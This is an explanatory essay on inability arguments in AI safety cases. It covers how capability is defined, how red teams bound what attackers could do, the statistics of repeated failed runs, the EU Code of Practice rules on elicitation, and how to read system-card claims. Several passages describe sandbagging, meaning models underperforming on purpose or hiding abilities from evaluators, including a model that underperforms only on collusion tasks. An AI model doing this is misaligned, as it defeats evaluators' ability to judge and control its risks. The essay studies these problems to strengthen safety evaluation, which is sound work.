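Developers make an inability argument when they claim that an AI system is safe because it could not cause a certain harm even if someone removed its safeguards. They use such arguments in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is unlikely to do serious damage in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares making a safety case to explaining why a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant, and a control argument is like pointing out that the robber is in jail.

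In their standard version, a red team (people acting as attackers) lists the ways someone could use the system to cause the harm. It then designs safe proxy tasks that the system would have to be able to do for any of those ways to work. The system fails these tasks even after the red team fine-tunes it to do them.

The rest of the argument concerns configurations nobody has run. The developer has to argue that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the system has, that the system will not gain the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as good as real users at finding strategies.

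### Two accounts of what "cannot" means

The simplest way to define a capability is by a success probability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by how often a model solves them with its current weights. It treats a correct answer as effectively impossible if the success probability is below a tiny threshold, and the task as reliably solvable if the probability is above a second, higher threshold. This is a reasonable way to study what training changes, but it defines capability under a single sampling distribution, so a password-locked model tested without its password would count as unable to program.

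Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the philosophy of human abilities. They treat the prompt, scaffold and sampling settings as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert checks vases for forgeries. The expert can fail in bad lighting while still having the expertise.

According to Harding and Sharadin, most researchers take a model to be able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it does so reliably. This is the condition p∗(E) ≥ t with every configuration in E. The problem is that E then includes prompts that contain the answer. Their example is a prompt that tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition.

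They therefore add trying to the definition, so that a model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds *when it tries*. Trying in this sense does not require intention. A model is trying to add if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. In the example, replacing 34 with 35 would leave the answer at 57, so the success does not count.

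Whether a model tried to do a task also affects how to read its failures. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose a model attempts a harmful request once in 10,000 runs and succeeds in half of those attempts. Its success probability across all runs is 0.005%, but on their account it can do the task. Or suppose a model fails in all 300 runs, and 280 of the failures are refusals. The usual calculation puts its success probability across all runs below 1% with 95% confidence. But the model made only 20 attempts, so its success probability when it tries could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

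Under the definition, a model has an ability if it succeeds under at least one set of background conditions, so a single success is enough to show the ability. The evaluation procedure tries several sets and concludes that the model lacks the ability if none of them works. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the model might still succeed under an untried set.

Redwood Research defines a capability more practically, as evaluators' upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many backdoors (hidden weaknesses) a model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators build a similar but safe task, get the best performance they can on it, and extrapolate to the deployment.

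Under this definition, a capability depends on the deployment as well as the model. A filter that blocks every dangerous answer lowers the probability of success. Harding and Sharadin would say that a model behind such a filter keeps its general ability and loses only the ability specific to that deployment.

Redwood Research's definition seems better for deciding whether to release a model, because it limits the elicitation set to what the deployment allows and requires evaluators to say whose attempts they are trying to bound. Under this definition, the number no longer applies once the deployment changes, for example when someone steals the weights. Harding and Sharadin's distinction is still useful for reading test logs, since repeated refusals can look like repeated failed attempts.

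### A stronger attacker in place of the user

Evaluators cannot try every prompt and scaffold that a malicious user might. Redwood Research suggests replacing the user with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it stands in for. If the bounding adversary fails, that person or model should fail too.

For human users, the bounding adversary is a red team. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are more skilled, and they can read the same published research on scaffolds and fine-tuning. They only have to be better than a terrorist at finding a configuration that works, even if they try different ones.

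The red team's chance of finding a working configuration should be compared with the chance that at least one of the attackers finds it. Suppose such a configuration exists, and the red team has a 90% chance of finding it while each attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If 10,000 attackers search independently, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed. The red team is 900 times as likely to find the configuration as any single attacker, but it still has a 10% chance of missing it.

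An ordinary input in deployment might also unlock dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing, for example by indicating to a sandbagging model that the evaluation is over. Comparing the red team's skill with the users' skill does not cover this case, because nobody has to be looking for such an input. Redwood Research treats it separately. For this case, evaluators have to build a stand-in for the model that behaves about as dangerously as the real one might. They can prompt a version that its developer trained to help with any request, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

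Experiments on models with hidden skills give some idea of how well fine-tuning works, but Redwood Research describes a simple way it can fail. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five chosen at random and test it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, such as colluding with another model, that task has a 50% chance of landing in the test half. If it does, training never penalises the underperformance, and the evaluators record a failure. A random split protects against this only when there are many tasks of each kind.

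Redwood Research also restricts the method to fixed deployments, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. No red team can anticipate every better scaffold that others will publish. The proposed remedy is to treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeat the evaluation as methods improve. This works only while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because otherwise the developer can't withdraw a model that has become dangerous. The model could also become more capable between evaluations, for example through a change of settings like the one that helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

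### Three hundred failures over twenty configurations

Suppose a red team picks 20 configurations and runs each one 15 times, and all 300 runs fail. What can the team infer about the average configuration and about the best one?

For the average, the evaluators can treat the runs as 300 draws at a single success rate. For a given average, the chance that every run fails is greatest when all the configurations have the same rate, so this gives a valid limit:

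(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1.0%.

The best configuration had only 15 runs of its own, so its limit comes from

(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 18%.

The second limit is as tight as the data allow. If one configuration succeeds 18% of the time and the other nineteen never do, the average success rate is 0.9%, and there is still about a one in twenty chance that all 300 runs fail.

To get the limit for the best configuration down to 1%, the red team needs about 300 failures under *each* configuration, or 6,000 runs in all:

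| Runs per configuration | Total runs | Limit on the average | Limit on the best of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 6,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy network is $168. At that rate, 6,000 runs would cost about a million dollars. Where they apply, rare-event methods could reduce the number of runs for each configuration, but not the number of configurations.

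### Why twenty tests need no correction

A limit on the best configuration's success probability does not need a stricter standard when researchers test 20 configurations instead of one. Researchers who run many statistical tests usually do have to correct for the number of tests, because each additional test makes it more likely that at least one gives a misleading result by chance.

If all 6,000 runs fail, the evaluators claim that none of the 20 success probabilities exceeds 1%. If that claim is false, at least one configuration has a success probability above 1%, and the evaluators would make the claim only if that configuration failed all 300 of its runs. The chance of that is below 5%, whatever happens in the other nineteen. Adding configurations creates more chances to refute the claim and doesn't raise the 5% limit.

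The same reasoning works if some runs succeed, provided that the evaluators report the largest of the 20 limits. That limit can be too low only if the limit for the truly best configuration is also too low. For example, if one configuration succeeds in three of its 300 runs and the others have no successes, the limit for the whole set is about 2.6%.

Other claims from the same data do need a correction. If each of 20 independent limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64%. This matters to a company that picks the configuration with the lowest limit for its product. A claim that a model *can* do something has a similar problem. Suppose each of the 20 configurations really succeeds 10% of the time and gets 15 runs. The chance that at least one of them succeeds four times or more is 68%, so an evaluator who reports only the best result will probably report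 a success rate of 27% or higher.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluators choose the configurations and the number of runs in advance. If they drop a configuration after it succeeds, perhaps because they decide its scaffold gave too much help, they have changed the elicitation set in response to the result. They may have a good reason, but they need to state it with the claim.

### The twenty-first configuration

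None of this applies to a configuration outside the 20. The 6,000 failures would have been just as likely whatever its success probability.

Evaluators can draw conclusions about untested configurations if they choose the tested ones at random from a larger population, such as the scaffolds that customers actually use. Random sampling lets them estimate how common good configurations are, but not how good the best one is. If 20 random configurations each fail all 300 runs, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that at most about 15% of the population succeeds more than 1% of the time. If they instead use the same 6,000 runs to test 300 random configurations 20 times each, and every run fails, they can say with the same confidence that at most about 1% of the population succeeds more than 14% of the time.

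The first design is better for bounding the success rate of a few setups that matter, and the second is better for finding a rare setup that works well. Neither is enough if people can copy one working setup, such as a published prompt.

A red team looks for the configurations most likely to work instead of drawing them at random, which is a good reason to take its failure more seriously than 20 random failures. How much more seriously depends on the red team's skill, which can't be determined by adding more runs.

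### Whether a test can set an upper limit at all

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. A success proves that the model has the ability, but after a failure, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they elicited the model's best performance. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success.

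Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in software. In the original results, the model exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. The Naptime project gave the same model a new scaffold, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A developer who had set the danger threshold at 50% would have thought from the original results that the model was comfortably below it.

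They also worry that a model with part of each skill a dangerous task requires might learn the rest from material in its prompt. Even a model that narrowly fails at every component could become able to do the task this way, so such failures are less reassuring than they look.

Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a task. They therefore propose a margin of safety, in which evaluators show that the model also fails at easier versions of the dangerous task. Their example of a plainly large margin is GPT-2, which is so weak that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even for GPT-2, they think it is hard to rule out every future advance in scaffolding.

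A margin measured in task difficulty is more convincing than one measured in percentage points, because a better scaffold alone raised success from 5% to 71% on the same tasks. A model that cannot find an obvious flaw in a short program, even after fine-tuning and with good tools, would need several improvements at once to break into a defended network. This argument still assumes that the hard task requires the easy skill. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that an AI system might exploit a weakness in an inhuman way that needs no competence at the easier proxy task.

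Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) instead restrict the elicitation set in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk breaks that claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by direct evidence. One is that the model does not raise a technical person with no security training to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.

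The claim is that the model's score on a set of security exercises, or a person's score with its help, stays below what apprentices score without it. To test this claim, evaluators need to know how well apprentices do on the exercises without the model. They then run the model in the setups an attacker could use, such as a chat with a person or an automated agent. The model may solve some exercises and still score below the apprentices.

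Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated ones, they ask for several rounds of improving the prompts, the scaffold and the fine-tuning on practice tasks. Evaluators stop when they see no more spurious failures, further effort brings little improvement, and ideally no known method would predictably bring a large one. They also suggest watching public leaderboards for better methods and setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for some improvement after release.

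This does not cover every attacker. A government, for example, might have a private database of software flaws and train the model on better examples than the evaluators have. The template also assumes, without evidence, that weak effort by the evaluators and sandbagging by the model are the only important reasons for under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues leave open the question "How many evaluation setups are enough?"

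The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, evaluators only have to consider what people can get a model to do. If evaluators are better at this than attackers, their failure is useful evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators can have an advantage if, for example, they can test and fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public can only send prompts that the developer monitors. They lose this advantage if the weights leak. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments. In 2024, they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important threats or abilities.

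Their objection is much harder to answer for an AI system that acts on its own. There is no human attacker to outperform, so evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit. A misaligned system might use abilities that evaluators failed to elicit, possibly because it hid them on purpose. Restricting the elicitation set to what users can do does not help, because the model chooses its own strategy.

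An upper limit is possible in principle for a stated group of users, but it is only as reliable as the comparison between those users and the red team. More runs do little to make it more reliable. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that the red team is weaker than the attackers, a 10% chance that the proxy tasks are poor, and a 5% chance that the statistical limit is wrong. The chance of at least one of these problems could be as high as 25%. Increasing the runs from 300 to about 530 per configuration would cut the 5% to 0.5%, but the total could still be as high as 20.5%.

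Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. That has already happened for some tasks. GPT-6 Astra took administrative control of Zero Energy in every completed run, so its developer can no longer argue that it cannot break into undefended networks of that kind, and has to rely on control arguments, such as the strength of the model's safeguards.

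### What the European code requires

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that developers' policies share an intention to evaluate models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to go further and require developers to publish their assumptions, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and to stop development if outside experts find the justifications inadequate.

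The European Union has made elicitation part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The rules underlying the code took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

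*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". Because of the word "likely", the standard is lower than the best performance under any possible setup. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the main requirement, in Appendix 3.2. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both the abilities of potential misusers and the way they expect people to use the model. Its examples of what to vary include computing budgets, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

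This requirement is close to what Goemans and colleagues propose. The developer must choose an elicitation set by asking who might misuse the model and what they could do with it. The chapter's definition of "model" widens the set further by including the most advanced versions, versions of these with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A developer therefore cannot meet the requirement by testing only the version that refuses.

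The chapter also defines two kinds of validity, which correspond roughly to the two halves of an inability argument. Results are internally valid if they are accurate for the test setting. Developers may show this with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and repeated runs under different conditions, such as stronger or weaker prompts. Results are externally valid if they are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one, which at least makes the transport assumption explicit.

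These are examples of acceptable evidence, and the definitions set no minimum number of configurations or runs. A developer could spread 300 runs over 20 configurations, report the 1% limit on the average success probability, and call the sample large. Whether that is enough would depend on how the regulator interprets "state of the art", a standard that changes as methods improve.

The code also requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.1 of the chapter lists under-elicitation in evaluations as one reason for it. A developer may treat a new model as no riskier than an older one already judged safe if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks. This comparison also needs a margin, wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in the developer's knowledge of the older model. The developer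 then doesn't have to estimate the new model's limit directly, but any mistake in the judgement about the older model carries over to the new one.

### Checking the conclusion of a system card

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests and safeguards. Suppose one states that a model "cannot carry out an attack on a company network". The evaluators tested a version without refusals under 20 combinations of prompt and tools. They used the developer's own scaffold, allowed ten million tokens per run and did no fine-tuning. The model failed 300 times under each combination.

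The word "cannot" covers far more than those 20 combinations:

| Setup | What the 6,000 failures show |
|---|---|
| One run under a tested configuration | Success probability of at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| A thousand runs under the same configuration | Almost no limit: at 1% per run, at least one success is nearly certain |
| The public version, which refuses most attacks | At most 1%, if safety training adds no hacking skill and the rest of the setup is the same |
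| The same configuration with 50 million tokens | Nothing, without evidence that longer runs had stopped helping |
| A scaffold that someone publishes next month | Nothing until the developer tests it |
| A copy that an attacker has fine-tuned | Nothing, though the claim can exclude it while the weights are secure |

The fourth row is the easiest to fix, because the developer can plot success on easier tasks against the budget and see whether the curve has levelled off. The last two rows depend on promises about the future, which are credible only if the developer says how it protects the weights and when it will repeat the tests.

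The evidence would support a longer conclusion, such as that the model's success probability is at most 1% per run under each of the 20 listed configurations, with 95% confidence. The conclusion would also include the attackers the red team was meant to outperform, the reasons for thinking it did, and a date on which the claim expires unless the developer has retested the model.
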